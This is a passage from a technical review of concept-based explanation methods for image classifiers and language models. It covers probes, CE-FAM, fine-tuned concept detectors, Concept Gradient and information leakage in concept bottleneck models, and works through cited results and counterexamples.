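Much of the information came from the word vectors, the lists of numbers that represent each word at the input. Ravichander and colleagues had started with vectors already trained on a large body of text. When they started with random vectors instead, the readouts were far less accurate, but still better than chance and still about equally accurate for both kinds of training. Image classifiers that start from ImageNet weights probably have the same problem, since a readout may detect something the network learned before it was trained on the task.

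In a further experiment, they trained networks to decide whether two strings of letters began with the same letter, and inserted the letter "c" at random into half of the strings. The "c" was irrelevant to the answer, yet readouts detected it well above chance. Networks with fewer units encoded it less and did the main task just as well, so spare capacity seems to partly explain why the larger networks encoded it.

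Those networks were small and of a kind that language researchers have largely abandoned, but newer models also encode information that does not determine their output. Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, gave the small language model Qwen2.5-3B prompts that assigned a different word to each of two keys, with 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) of filler after each assignment. The model then had to give the first key's word. It was right in 20% of 800 trials. In 64% of its errors, it answered with another of the roughly 50 candidate words. In those wrong-candidate trials, a linear readout from the final layer identified the correct word 74% of the time, compared with about 2% for guessing.

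The 74% is the highest of four results. With 512 tokens of filler, the readout was right in 39% of such trials. In a harder task, where the prompt repeatedly assigned new words to the same key and the correct answer was the first one, it was right in 35% with the shorter filler and 12% with the longer. All four figures are well above chance. The readout from a middle layer reached only 8% even in the easiest setting.

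Karim and colleagues describe the correct word as encoded but not used. That it is encoded is well supported, at least for these artificial prompts, but it is less certain that it is not used. They measure use by how much the model's answers reveal about the correct word, so information that could have raised the correct word's score, but not enough to make it the model's answer, would count as mostly unused. To find out whether the information had any effect, a researcher would have to change it, for example by erasing it from the activations, and observe the output.

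### CE-FAM

*CE-FAM* (Kuroki and Yamasaki, 2025) combines a readout with such a change to the activations. It is meant to show which concepts are in an image, where they are and how much each contributed to the label. It uses CLIP only to train and interpret a branch that takes its input from the classifier.

Each layer of an image classifier such as ResNet50 has many channels, and each channel is a grid of activations covering the image, called an activation map. Kuroki and Yamasaki average each map from four stages of the network into a single number, which gives 3,840 values per image. A small network h, called the branch, turns these values into 512 numbers, the length of CLIP's image vector.

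They train the branch on ImageNet photographs to make its output match CLIP's vector for the same photograph. Nobody labels any concepts. An optional second term in training also makes the branch's concept scores match CLIP's for a chosen list of concepts. To score a new image for a phrase t, such as "blue feather", they combine the branch's output with CLIP's vector for the phrase:

S_t = h(z) · E_text(t)

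where z is the list of 3,840 values and E_text is CLIP's text encoder.

To draw the concept's region, the method weights each channel by how fast S_t rises as the channel's activations increase, averaged over the grid. It then sums the weighted activation maps and sets negative values to zero. The resulting map shows where in the image the evidence for the concept lies. Each of the four stages produces one such map, and the method selects the stage whose channels matter most to S_t.

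**Measuring the contribution.** The method ranks the channels by weight times average activation and takes the top ones (20, for example). It masks them one after another, replacing each value with the average over all channels in that layer, and plots how far the classifier's probability for the class falls. The area under this curve is the concept's contribution, which is negative if masking makes the class more probable.

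Masking changes what the classifier computes, so it can show whether those channels affect the label, which no surrogate fitted to CLIP scores can do. The inference from the channels to the concept is doubtful, however. Suppose the branch's score for "grass" is 0.6 × stripes + 0.8 × grass, because CLIP has given high grass scores to photographs of zebras. For an image with activations of 2 for stripes and 1 for grass, the stripes channel ranks first. Masking replaces its value with the average, 1.5, and the zebra logit falls from 6 to 4.5. Masking the grass channel then doesn't change the logit, but the method attributes the whole fall to "grass".

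Kazmierczak and colleagues found that CLIP's scores tend to follow the class of the image, so the branch may well learn mixtures of this kind. Kuroki and Yamasaki themselves note that CLIP is influenced more by an image's prominent features than by finer ones. The branch is also much more complex than a simple readout. For ResNet50, it has about 10 million weights in three layers, enough to compute concepts that the classifier may never compute.

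Kuroki and Yamasaki tested the regions against the ground-truth masks in Broden, a collection of 63,305 images. The masks mark where objects, parts, colours and materials appear. Their measure of overlap is 0 for a random region and 1 for an ideal one, and they count a concept as located if the overlap exceeds 0.5. They compared CE-FAM with CLIP-Dissect and WWW, which match each concept to single channels. The table shows the percentage of concepts located in ResNet50 using only each method's top-ranked region.

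| Method | Objects | Parts | Colours | Materials | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect | 14.7 | 5.0 | 15.4 | 7.0 | 10.5 |
| WWW | 11.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 4.8 |
| CE-FAM | 29.9 | 11.0 | 4.4 | 14.5 | 14.9 |

CE-FAM has the best average but still misses about 85% of concepts. It does worse than CLIP-Dissect on colours, possibly because a few channels are enough to represent a colour and adding more brings in noise. The paper's main comparison gives CE-FAM a higher average, 24.7%, but that evaluation compared four candidate regions with the masks and kept the best one, which a user could not do. CE-FAM is much better at finding whole objects. On ImageNet photographs, with the class names as concepts, it located 74%, against 66% and 67% for the other two methods.

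Even a perfect region would show only that the concept score depends on the right part of the image. The contributions are the part of the explanation that concerns the classifier's reasoning, and Kuroki and Yamasaki judged them only by looking at examples. In a photograph of a tench, "fish" had a large effect, as one would expect. In another example, the classifier mistook an indigo bunting, a blue bird, for a goldfinch, and "yellow" had a large negative contribution to the correct class. When Kuroki and Yamasaki masked the yellow regions of the photograph, the classifier gave the right answer. This check is useful because it changes the image rather than the channels, but it covers only one photograph.

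The CE-FAM paper does not measure the contributions more systematically, explaining that no ground truth is available. Researchers can create an approximate ground truth by planting a concept in the training data, as Kim and colleagues did with captions and Rane and colleagues with the microscope lens. If CE-FAM gave the lens a large contribution in the classifier that had learned the shortcut and almost none in the one that had never seen a lens, its contributions would deserve much more trust.

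## Detectors made by fine-tuning a copy of the classifier

A linear readout may be too weak to detect a concept that the classifier uses, and a large nonlinear one may be too powerful. A copy of the classifier's later layers, retrained to detect the concept, should have about the right power because it has the same structure as the layers it replaces.

### Retraining the upper layers

Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili freeze the lower part of the classifier, g, and retrain a copy of the upper part, f, on images with and without the concept. Because the copy starts from f's weights, it should need fewer images than a new network would. For an image x, g outputs a list of activations a = g(x), and c(a) is the copy's concept score.

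Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili choose the cut by starting at the last layer, where retraining takes the least compute, and working backwards until the copy detects the concept accurately. If it never does, they conclude that the concept is too complex for the network.

### What failure and success show

They also make the stronger claim that if a copy of f cannot detect a concept from the activations, the concept cannot have influenced the classifier's output. To use "curved beak", for example, f would have to extract it from a, and a copy with the same structure could then do the same. Traces of the concept might remain in the layer, but f could not use them.

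This argument is about what the copy could learn, and in an experiment it may learn less than that. A few dozen images may be too few to retrain several layers, or training may settle on poor weights. *Overlooked Factors in Concept Based Explanations* (2023) found that concepts are often harder to learn than the classes they are meant to explain, so such failures may be common. Working backwards through the layers gives some protection against misreading such a failure. If the same images train an accurate copy from the third layer but not from the fifth, a shortage of images is a less likely explanation for the failure at the fifth.

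In one example, Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili examined concept detectors from an earlier study for the last hidden layer of a network that classifies scenes. The images with the highest scores for "sheep", "cow" and "elephant" showed dirt fields, such as a horse racing track, and some images scored highest for more than one animal. Detectors that had learned the usual background of animal photographs would also produce this result, but Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili concluded that the network had merged the animals into a general "animal" concept and forgotten the original three.

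Partial use is a deeper problem because more data does not solve it. Suppose the only activation that f uses is 1 for red balls and 0 for everything else. Half of all objects are red and, independently of colour, a tenth are balls. The best possible detector for "red" correctly classifies the red balls (5% of objects) and everything that isn't red (50%), so its accuracy is 55%. An analyst would probably call that a failure, even though repainting any red ball another colour would change f's label for it.

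Even a detector with an accuracy of exactly 50% would not show that the activation is independent of the concept. Suppose the activation is 1 if an object is red or a ball but not both, and that half of the objects are red and half are balls. Then half of the objects are red whether the activation is 1 or 0, so no detector can do better than guessing whether an object is red, however much data it has. Yet changing whether an object is red always flips the activation. Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili mention this kind of relationship (an "exclusive or") as something that linear models cannot represent, but it is also a counterexample to their argument from undetectability.

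Something similar may happen in trained networks. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision transformers that counted objects. These networks divide an image into patches and keep a list of activations, called a token, for each patch. Replacing the objects' tokens in the middle layers changed the predicted count, although probes could recover little about the count from those tokens. This shows that low probe accuracy is a poor reason to dismiss part of a network. It is not a clean counterexample, because a copy of the later layers might have recovered more than the probes did, and replacing a token changes everything in it.

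If the copy fails to detect a concept, the result is therefore suggestive at best. It is stronger evidence than when a linear readout fails, and stronger still if the copy detects other concepts after fine-tuning on similar amounts of data.

When the copy succeeds, the concept is encoded in the layer, but the classifier may not use it. *An empirical study of task and feature correlations* (2025) shows that a little retraining can make a network respond to features it had ignored. The researchers trained a network on images whose left and right sides mattered for two unrelated tasks. The network learned the left-hand task and almost completely ignored the right side. After they retrained only its output layer on the right-hand task, it responded to features on the right while keeping most of its original features on the left.

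A fine-tuned detector may therefore respond both to things the classifier ignores and to things that have nothing to do with the concept.

### Necessary and sufficient concepts

Once they have an accurate copy, Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili ask how the concept relates to a class. A concept is necessary for a class if every image the classifier puts in the class has the concept, and sufficient if every image with the concept goes into the class. They call a concept negative necessary if its absence is necessary for the class, and negative sufficient if its absence is sufficient.

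To measure necessity, they run the classifier and the copy on a set of unlabelled images and look for counterexamples. At a threshold t, a counterexample is an image whose class probability is above t but whose concept probability is below 1 − t. They calculate

P = share of images with class probability above t that are not counterexamples

R = share of images with concept probability below 1 − t that are not counterexamples

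F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The necessity score is F1 averaged over t from 0 to 1. The sufficiency score is the same average with the class and the concept swapped.

They tested the scores on AlexNet, an early image classifier, which they trained to tell cats from dogs in photographs with a word written on them. When the word always matched the animal, the caption "dog" had a necessity score of 0.98 for the class "dog". When the words were random, the scores showed no clear relation between caption and class. In another test, each handwritten digit had its own pair of colours. The colours of the digit 1 had a necessity score of 0.86 for the class "1", and their absence had a necessity score of 0.93 for the class "0".

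The copy's extra power mattered in an early layer, AlexNet's third. There, the absence of the caption "cat" should have been both necessary and sufficient for "dog", and with the copy the two scores were 0.78 and 0.89. With a linear readout, all four scores were almost the same, so they didn't reveal the relation.

These results are convincing for planted concepts, but the score is hard to interpret for other concepts. Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili treat a score of 0.5 as no relationship, but their proof assumes that the probabilities are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. Confident networks mostly give probabilities close to 0 or 1. If "sky" is in 90% of images, a class covers 10%, and the two are unrelated, then P and R are both 0.9 at nearly every threshold, and sky gets a necessity score of about 0.9. That is higher than the score for the colours planted as a cue for the digit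 classifier.

The score also has the same weakness as a surrogate fitted to separate detectors. It compares two outputs across a set of images, so snow can look necessary for "wolf" when the classifier uses only ears. Later definitions require changing the input. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) fixes some features, or averages over their possible values, and measures how the prediction responds. *Beyond Sufficiency* (2026), which concerns data recorded over time, calls part of the input necessary if removing it changes the prediction. A necessity score from Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili's method supports such a claim only if the concept varies across the images independently of everything else the classifier might use.

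### Concept Gradient

Concept Gradient (Bai, Ravikumar and colleagues, 2022) makes fuller use of the shared layers. It compares how the classifier and the copy respond to the same small change in the activations.

With a single activation, the calculation is ordinary calculus. If raising the activation by one unit raises the concept score by 2 and the zebra logit by 6, then the logit rises by 3 for each unit of the concept. With many activations, there are many ways to raise the concept score by the same amount, and they affect the logit differently. Concept Gradient uses the shortest step. For one concept and class k, this gives

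CG(x) = ∇c(a) · ∇f_k(a) / ‖∇c(a)‖²

where ∇c and ∇f_k are the gradients of the concept score and the logit, and ‖∇c‖ is the length of the concept's gradient. For several concepts and classes at once, the formula becomes

CG(x) = ∇c(a)† ∇f(a)

Here each gradient is a matrix with one column per concept or class, and † marks the pseudo-inverse, which generalises the inverse to matrices that don't have one.

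The shortest step is meant to change the concept and nothing else. Suppose one activation stands for colour and another for shape, and the logit is colour − shape. Raising colour by 1 raises the logit by 1. A step that also raised shape by α would change the logit by 1 − α, which would no longer measure the effect of colour alone. The shortest step sets α to 0.

That works only if the detector responds to colour alone. In the earlier example of stripes and grass, the detector for "grass" points partly towards stripes, and Concept Gradient gives the same misleading value of 1.8 as the concept activation vector.

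If the detector is linear, c(a) = w · a + b, its gradient is w for every image, and Concept Gradient equals the sensitivity used in TCAV divided by the length of w. This division doesn't change the sign, so the TCAV scores are the same. A nonlinear detector can have a different gradient for each image, which allows Concept Gradient to handle concepts whose boundary isn't straight.

The extra division matters when activations have very different scales. In an example from Bai and colleagues, the logit is 10h₀ + h₁ and the concepts are 100h₀ and h₁. The logit rises by 0.1 per unit of the first concept and by 1 per unit of the second. Concept Gradient gives these correct values, but the concept activation vector gives 10 and 1, which reverses the order of the two concepts. In their bird experiments, however, the choice of scaling made almost no difference.

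Whether concepts are treated separately or together matters more. Suppose the logit is x₀ + x₁ and the concepts are x₀ and x₀ + 0.1x₁. Their Concept Gradients are 1 and about 1.09 when computed separately, but −9 and 10 when computed together, because each value then measures how the logit changes with one concept while the other stays fixed. Bai and colleagues recommend separate treatment, which agreed much better with human labels on the birds. But separate treatment gives credit to a concept that merely accompanies another, and agreement with labels cannot show whether the explanation is faithful to the classifier.

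To choose how many layers to retrain, Bai and colleagues start with a completely frozen copy of the classifier. They unfreeze the last layer, train it on the concept and measure the copy's accuracy on new images. They then unfreeze the layer before it and repeat, stopping when accuracy no longer improves. By default, they calculate the gradients at the layer just below the retrained part.

The rule balances two risks. The detector may not capture the concept if too few layers are retrained, but retraining too many means it can use information that the classifier does not use, and its gradient may point in a different direction. In a test with five random seeds, the detector's gradients varied more from run to run when retraining began in earlier layers.

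However, a detector's accuracy is a weak guide to the first risk. *Probing the Probes* (2025) argues that even accurate probes are more likely to capture spurious correlations than the intended concept alone. A fine-tuned copy can learn a wider range of such correlations than a linear probe can.

### Comparing degrees of sharing

Bai and colleagues also tested directly whether a detector gives better explanations when it resembles the classifier. They trained Inception v3, ResNet50 and VGG16 to recognise the species in CUB, and used the usual 112 concepts, with every bird of a species given the same labels. For each image, they ranked the concepts by Concept Gradient and calculated the share of the concepts labelled present that were in the top 30 (recall@30), top 40 and top 50.

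The first experiment paired each classifier with detectors of all three architectures. Each cell gives recall@30, recall@40 and recall@50.

| Classifier | Inception v3 detector | ResNet50 detector | VGG16 detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 0.87 / 0.93 / 0.96 | 0.54 / 0.62 / 0.68 | 0.49 / 0.56 / 0.62 |
| ResNet50 | 0.62 / 0.71 / 0.76 | 0.93 / 0.98 / 0.99 | 0.55 / 0.63 / 0.69 |
| VGG16 | 0.53 / 0.61 / 0.66 | 0.61 / 0.70 / 0.76 | 0.95 / 0.99 / 0.99 |

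A random choice of concepts would score about 0.27, 0.36 and 0.45. The mismatched detectors score well above that, but far below the matched ones.

The second experiment kept the architecture the same and changed only the detector's starting weights. The matching figures indicate that the classifier was Inception v3.

| Detector's starting weights | Concept accuracy | Recall@30 | Recall@40 | Recall@50 |
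|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 91.6% | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| The bird classifier's | 97.2% | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.96 |

The results of Bai and colleagues suggest that the starting weights matter more than the architecture, although they conclude that using the same architecture is crucial. A ResNet50 detector cannot start from the weights of an Inception v3 classifier, so the first experiment changed both the architecture and the starting weights. For the Inception v3 classifier, starting from weights other than the classifier's was enough to reduce recall@30 from 0.87 to 0.58. Changing the architecture as well reduced it only a little further, to 0.54 or 0.49.

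They attribute the benefit of sharing to redundant information in images. Many networks can perform the same task equally well with different cues, and a detector that starts from the classifier is more likely to use the classifier's cues. Another of their experiments fits this explanation. They trained a small network on two input numbers, with concepts whose true effects on the output they knew (0.36 and 0.23). Although the detectors were separate networks, the typical error of Concept Gradient was only about 0.06. With only two inputs, the networks had little redundant information to use differently.

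The bird experiments are much weaker evidence, because neither recall nor the comparison of TCAR with human labels measures whether the classifier uses a concept. A medical example has the same problem. Concept Gradient ranked complications of a heart attack by their effect on a network's prediction of death, and the ranking largely agreed with the medical literature. This agreement makes the ranking plausible, but the network could have been using something else.

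A detector could achieve perfect recall without detecting any concept. Suppose the copy recognises the species and calculates the score for each concept, such as "curved beak", by adding the logits of all species labelled with it and subtracting those of all the others. If the species' gradients have equal lengths and are at right angles, Concept Gradient is positive for every species with the label and negative for every species without it, so it ranks each species' labelled concepts first. A copy of the bird classifier could learn this shortcut easily because it already computes the species, whereas a network starting from ImageNet weights would have to learn the species first.

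The detectors also differ in how accurately they detect the concept, which makes the comparison even harder. The detector that started from ImageNet weights had an error rate of 8.4%, compared with 2.8% for the other. A detector that captures the concept poorly will probably give a poor explanation, regardless of what it shares with the classifier.

The input gradients of unrelated networks may also be a bad basis for comparison. Bai and colleagues calculated gradients with respect to the pixels in both experiments, because networks with different architectures have no layer in common except the image itself. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) compared such gradients for five networks trained on ImageNet, including ResNet50 and VGG16, and found that the gradients of any two networks were almost at right angles for most images. *FlyHack* (2026) compared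 networks of the same size trained from different random starts, and found an average cosine similarity of −0.08 between their input gradients. That figure comes from only six ordered pairs, but it suggests that sharing an architecture is not enough to align the gradients.

Networks with dissimilar gradients may still rely on similar cues. *Orthogonal Deep Models As Defense Against Black-Box Attacks* (2020) reports that networks trained to have different gradients generally focused on the same regions of an image. This is only rough evidence, since two networks can focus on the same bird but use different features of it. Still, the low recall of mismatched detectors may reflect how Concept Gradient compares networks rather than a difference in the cues they use. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) notes that some researchers measure how alike two networks are by how closely their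 gradients align. On that view, it is unsurprising that a copy of the classifier does best.

Nobody appears to have independently replicated the two experiments. When Bai, Yeh and colleagues (2023) published the work as *Concept Gradients*, they revised the main results but left the tables for these two experiments essentially unchanged. For Inception v3, the main recall@30 was 0.98 in the preprint. In the published version it is 0.61 for individual images and 0.79 for whole classes, compared with 0.56 and 0.62 for concept activation vectors. The method still outperforms the linear one, but by much less for individual images. The revised detectors are also less accurate, at about 79%, so the older tables are not comparable with the new results.

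The published version includes a comparison in which concept accuracy hardly changes, staying between 79.0% and 79.5%. Bai and colleagues made ResNet50 detectors progressively less like the classifier by duplicating blocks of layers. With four times as many blocks, recall@30 for individual images fell slightly, from 0.614 to 0.594 in one case and from 0.627 to 0.613 in the other. For whole classes, it rose from 0.808 to 0.820 and from 0.827 to 0.857. A moderate change in architecture therefore seems to matter very little when accuracy is nearly constant.

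### The planted caption

Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili had already tested gradients more directly. They examined the AlexNet trained on matching captions using images with all four combinations of animal (dog or cat) and caption. The absence of the caption "cat" had a necessity score of 0.96 for the class "dog". Because the caption varied independently of the animal in these images, this is good evidence that the classifier relied on the caption.

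An explanation of the class "dog" should therefore have given the caption "cat" a negative effect. With a linear detector, however, the derivative of the class output in the direction of the caption was positive for every image. The fine-tuned copy gave similar results. Concept Gradient has the same sign as this derivative, so it would have given the "cat" caption a positive effect on "dog".

Bai and colleagues acknowledge that gradients describe small changes and that studying larger ones requires interventions. Replacing one caption with another is a large change, which may explain the contradiction. The copy may also have kept features from the dog classifier that were unrelated to captions, as the retrained network did in the left-hand and right-hand tasks. In that case, starting from the classifier's weights would align the two gradients without making the explanation more faithful.

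## Training the concepts and the class together

Separate detectors, readouts and fine-tuned copies leave the original classifier unchanged. Engineers who are still building a classifier can instead use the concept labels to train it. They can add a parallel head, which predicts the concepts alongside the class, or build a concept bottleneck, which computes the class from the concept scores.

### Two outputs on shared layers

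A loss is a number that measures how wrong an output is, and training adjusts the weights to reduce it. A network with parallel heads has one loss for each output, and training minimises their weighted sum:

total loss = class loss + λ × concept loss

The weight λ sets how much the concepts count in training. Both losses affect the shared layers, but only one directly affects each output's own weights.

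This sum doesn't require the two outputs to use the same features. Suppose the last shared layer has two units, one for curved beaks and one for mudflats, and curlews are the only birds in the training photographs with either feature. The concept output could use only the beak unit and the class output only the mudflat unit, and both losses would be low. For a curlew on a lawn, the network would still detect a curved beak but would get the species wrong. A network whose class output used the beak unit instead would have the same training losses and the same concept outputs.

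When the concepts and the class are trained together, high concept accuracy is even weaker evidence that the classifier uses the concepts than with a readout. A readout is trained on a frozen classifier that learned without concept labels, but in joint training the concept loss puts concept information into the shared layers whether or not the class output uses it. Researchers working on fraud detection have warned that this kind of training may decouple the decision from its explanation.

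Training on concept labels can improve the class output. Koh and colleagues trained a network with parallel heads on the CUB bird photographs as a baseline, and it misidentified the species in 16.2% of photographs, compared with 17.5% for a standard network. But every bird of a species had the same concept labels, so the concept labels partly duplicated the species labels. The improvement does not show that the class output used any particular concept.

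### Attention heads behind the two outputs

In *Transferring Visual Explainability from Self-Explaining to Prediction-Only Vision Transformers via Task Arithmetic*, Yoshikawa, Kawashima and colleagues (2025) measured how much of a network's computation two such outputs share. Their networks are vision transformers, in which each layer has several attention heads that pass information between patches of the image. These are different from the "heads" that produce the outputs.

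One output gives the class logits. The other scores how much each patch contributes to a class, so the explanations are regions of the image, not named concepts. Training minimises a weighted sum of the two losses, usually with a weight of 0.8 on the class loss and 0.2 on the explanation loss. Yoshikawa and colleagues trained the explanation output of the smaller of their two networks to reproduce patch scores they had calculated by altering each image 500 times and recording how a classifier responded.

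To find out which attention heads mattered for each output, they estimated how much each loss would change if a head's output were zero:

effect of a head = average of |z · ∇L|

Here z is the head's output at one position in the image, ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to z, and the average covers 256 images and all positions. Each head gets one value for classification and one for explanation. The overlap is the correlation between the two sets of values, which is 1 if the heads' relative importance is the same for both outputs.

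Over ten datasets, the average correlation was 0.49 in the smaller network, which has 144 heads, and 0.90 in the larger one, which has 384. The smaller network's results ranged from 0.22 to 0.75. Its first six layers had correlations between 0.90 and 0.98 when considered one at a time, but the last layer had only 0.43. The comparison is not quite fair, because the larger network learned from patch scores based on the classifier's own gradients, which may have increased the overlap.

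The most informative control used networks trained only to classify. Their average correlations were 0.54 and 0.90, not detectably different from those of the networks trained on both tasks, so joint training did not create the overlap. Yoshikawa and colleagues think it arises because both outputs depend on the same attention layers.

The same control shows that overlap does not make an explanation good. On almost the same ten datasets, the smaller classification-only networks' patch rankings had a rank correlation of −0.15 with the reference scores, compared with 0.24 with explanation training, although the overlap was about the same. Two outputs can also depend on the same attention head without using the same feature, because each head in these networks outputs 64 numbers at each position.

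Yoshikawa and colleagues have better evidence of faithfulness from hiding patches. To give classifiers the ability to explain their predictions, they took the difference in weights between a network trained with explanations and one trained without, and added it to classifiers trained on other images. Then they masked patches in order of importance and recorded how the probability of the predicted class changed. They compared the classifiers' own explanations with ones calculated by repeatedly altering the image, using four measures on each of ten datasets. The classifiers' explanations were at least as good in 36 of the 40 comparisons, and better than random ones in all 40.

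Agreement with the reference scores was a less reliable guide. When the researchers shuffled the reference explanations among the training images, so that most images had the wrong one, the resulting weights still gave 96% of the improvement in rank correlation, but only 57% of the improvement in finding the single most important patch. Much of an explanation output's score can apparently come from learning which parts of a picture usually matter.

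### Three ways to train a bottleneck

Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the two parts of a bottleneck: g, which predicts the concept scores, and f, which computes the class from them. With c for the true concept labels, y for the true class, and L_C and L_Y for the concept and class losses, the objectives are:

| Training | Objective for g | Objective for f |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | minimise L_C(g(x), c) | minimise L_Y(f(c), y) |
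| Sequential | minimise L_C(g(x), c) | then minimise L_Y(f(g(x)), y), with g fixed |
| Joint | minimise L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ L_C(g(x), c) | the same sum, at the same time |

L_C is the sum of the concept losses. The joint objective resembles the one for parallel heads, but here the class loss depends on f(g(x)), so all information about the class must pass through the concept scores. The model becomes an ordinary classifier with a narrow layer as λ approaches zero, and approaches the sequential model as λ grows.

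Koh and colleagues chose the λ that gave the best class accuracy while keeping concept accuracy high, which was 1 for knee X-rays and 0.01 for birds. The sum for birds contains 112 concept losses, so even with λ at 0.01, their average counts about as much as the class loss.

The table gives their results. The X-ray column shows the root mean square error in the four-level arthritis grade. The concept error for the standard network comes from linear readouts.

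| Model | X-ray grade error | Bird species error | Bird concept error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Standard network | 0.441 | 17.5% | 9.3% |
| Parallel heads | 0.425 | 16.2% | – |

On the X-rays, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy, and the sequential and joint models were slightly better than the standard network. On the birds, independent and sequential training were clearly worse than the standard network, and joint training closed most of the gap. Koh and colleagues point out that joint training can change a model's concepts to improve its class predictions. The concept error does not suggest that this happened, since it was lowest for the joint model.

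Zhang, Barry and Brandao (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability*, summarise the usual view of the three training methods. Joint training often gives the best class accuracy, but the concepts may drift from their intended meanings. Independent training keeps the concepts closest to their human meanings, but f learns from perfect labels and then receives imperfect scores. Sequential training is a compromise, since f learns from the scores it will receive and g never learns from the class labels.

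In all three, the class is guaranteed to depend on the image only through the concept scores. This is an advantage over parallel heads and over every detector attached to a finished classifier, but it applies only to the bottleneck's own labels. If a hospital already uses a standard network and its engineers train a bottleneck on the same X-rays, the bottleneck's scores do not explain the old network's grades. The two kinds of network can differ considerably inside. On the birds, linear readouts from the standard network made about three times as many concept errors as the bottlenecks did, so a linear function could not read equally accurate concepts from the standard network.

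The guarantee also concerns the scores themselves, not the concepts they are named after.

### Leakage

Suppose a bottleneck has only one concept, "curved beak", and has to distinguish curlews from ibises, which both have curved beaks. The true concept label is 1 for every bird, so f should only be able to guess. But g might output 0.95 for curlews and 0.85 for ibises. Both scores round to 1, so the concept accuracy is perfect, and f can identify every bird by checking whether the score is above 0.9. A reader would take 0.95 to mean that the beak is very probably curved, but f uses it to identify the bird as a curlew.

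Researchers call this leakage. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) distinguish leakage about the class, as in this example, from leakage about other concepts, as when a score for beaks also reveals the colour of the wings. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, writes the condition for the first kind as

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

where Ĉ is the concept score, C the true concept label and Y the class. I stands for mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If there are equal numbers of curlews and ibises, C carries no information about the species, while Ĉ carries one bit, the answer to a single yes-or-no question.

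Joint training causes leakage because the class loss directly rewards scores that help f. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that leakage also happens in sequential training, when g never learns from the class labels.

They made an artificial dataset in which each example had two numerical features, exactly one of three concepts and one of two classes. About 60% of the examples belonged to the positive class. The boundary between the classes cut across the concepts, so examples with the same concept could belong to different classes. They then trained several small networks:

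| Input to the class predictor | Class accuracy |
|---|---|
| True concept labels | 74.5% |
| Concept scores squashed to between 0 and 1 | 89.5% |
| Unrestricted concept scores | 95.9% |
| The two original features | 99.3% |

Class accuracy rose by more than 21 percentage points when the output of the concept predictor with unrestricted scores replaced the true concept labels. Accuracy should have fallen, because the predictor identified the right concept only 87.0% of the time.

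With true labels, f receives only three different inputs, so it has to give the same answer for every example with the same concept. At best, it can assign two of the concepts to the positive class and the third to the negative one. But the scores also vary among examples with the same concept, depending on where each example lies in the original data. Mahinpei and colleagues plotted the scores and found a mildly distorted copy of the two original features. The class boundary was still visible in the copy, so f could learn it.

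Accuracy was 89.5% in one case and 95.9% in the other, although the concepts and the data were the same and only the form of the scores changed. A bottleneck's accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how relevant its concepts are to the class.

In a more extreme test, the task was to tell odd from even handwritten digits in a collection with no fours or fives, and the concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5". Both concepts' true labels were "no" for every image, so they were useless for the task. A sequential bottleneck still reached 69% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

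Rounding the scores to 0 or 1 reduces the problem but does not eliminate it. Mahinpei and colleagues replaced the named concepts with random ones, each defined by a random flat boundary through the space of possible images, and again predicted whether digits were even. With 100 such concepts, the unrounded scores gave an accuracy of 92%. The yes-or-no labels still gave 78%, even though they had no meaning a person could identify, because a long enough list of yes-or-no answers can describe an image quite well whatever the questions are.

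Leakage is worst when the list lacks a concept that the class depends on. In another artificial dataset, three yes-or-no concepts were independent and evenly split, and the class was positive if at least two of them were true. The first two concepts determine the class when they agree, which happens half the time. Otherwise, the class is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the best possible accuracy from those two alone is 75%. A joint bottleneck with scores for only those two concepts exceeded 90% when λ was 0.1 or less, because both scores also encoded information about the third.

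Mahinpei and colleagues also gave the network an extra unit with no assigned concept, hoping it would learn the missing concept. The unit did not do so consistently across training runs, and the scores for the two named concepts still contained information about the missing one.

### Whether different models leak in the same way

If each joint model encoded the extra information in its own arbitrary way, researchers might be able to remove it by exchanging concept scores between models. A class predictor could not decode another model's extra information, so it would have to rely on what the scores have in common, which should be the concepts.

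An informal experiment on the CUB birds suggests that this does not work well. The researcher trained two joint bottlenecks from the same ImageNet network, each with newly initialised concept layers, and then gave each class predictor the other model's scores half of the time. The change barely affected accuracy, because the two models had learned to encode the hidden information in much the same way and at about the same speed.

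The experiment used each photograph's own concept labels rather than the majority vote for the species, which makes the effect of leakage easier to see. Joint models identified about 70% of the test birds and sequential ones about 40%. When the researcher replaced all the scores with concept labels, accuracy fell to about 15% for the joint models and 30% for the sequential ones, so the joint models' advantage had depended on something other than the labelled concepts.

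When only one of the two models used dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, their scores became less interchangeable but still worked far better than a sequential model's. Large differences in the weight on the concept loss made the scores even less interchangeable. Models trained from scratch did not share a code, though they were also much less accurate. The shared code therefore seems to come largely from the shared pretrained network. This fits the results of Bai and colleagues on fine-tuned copies, where the starting weights appeared to matter more than the architecture.

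Much of the hidden information was in the scores for concepts that are nearly always absent or nearly always present. These scores carry little information of their own, so a model can use them to encode other information. An unexpected score for a very rare concept in an explanation may therefore deserve particular suspicion.

The codes were similar but not identical. Even when two models had the same settings, a small network could tell with 82% accuracy which one had produced a set of scores, or with 98% accuracy if both models used dropout. A class predictor trained on both models' scores could therefore learn to treat the two sets of scores differently, which is another reason to doubt that exchanging scores would remove leakage.

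### Restricting the information in a score

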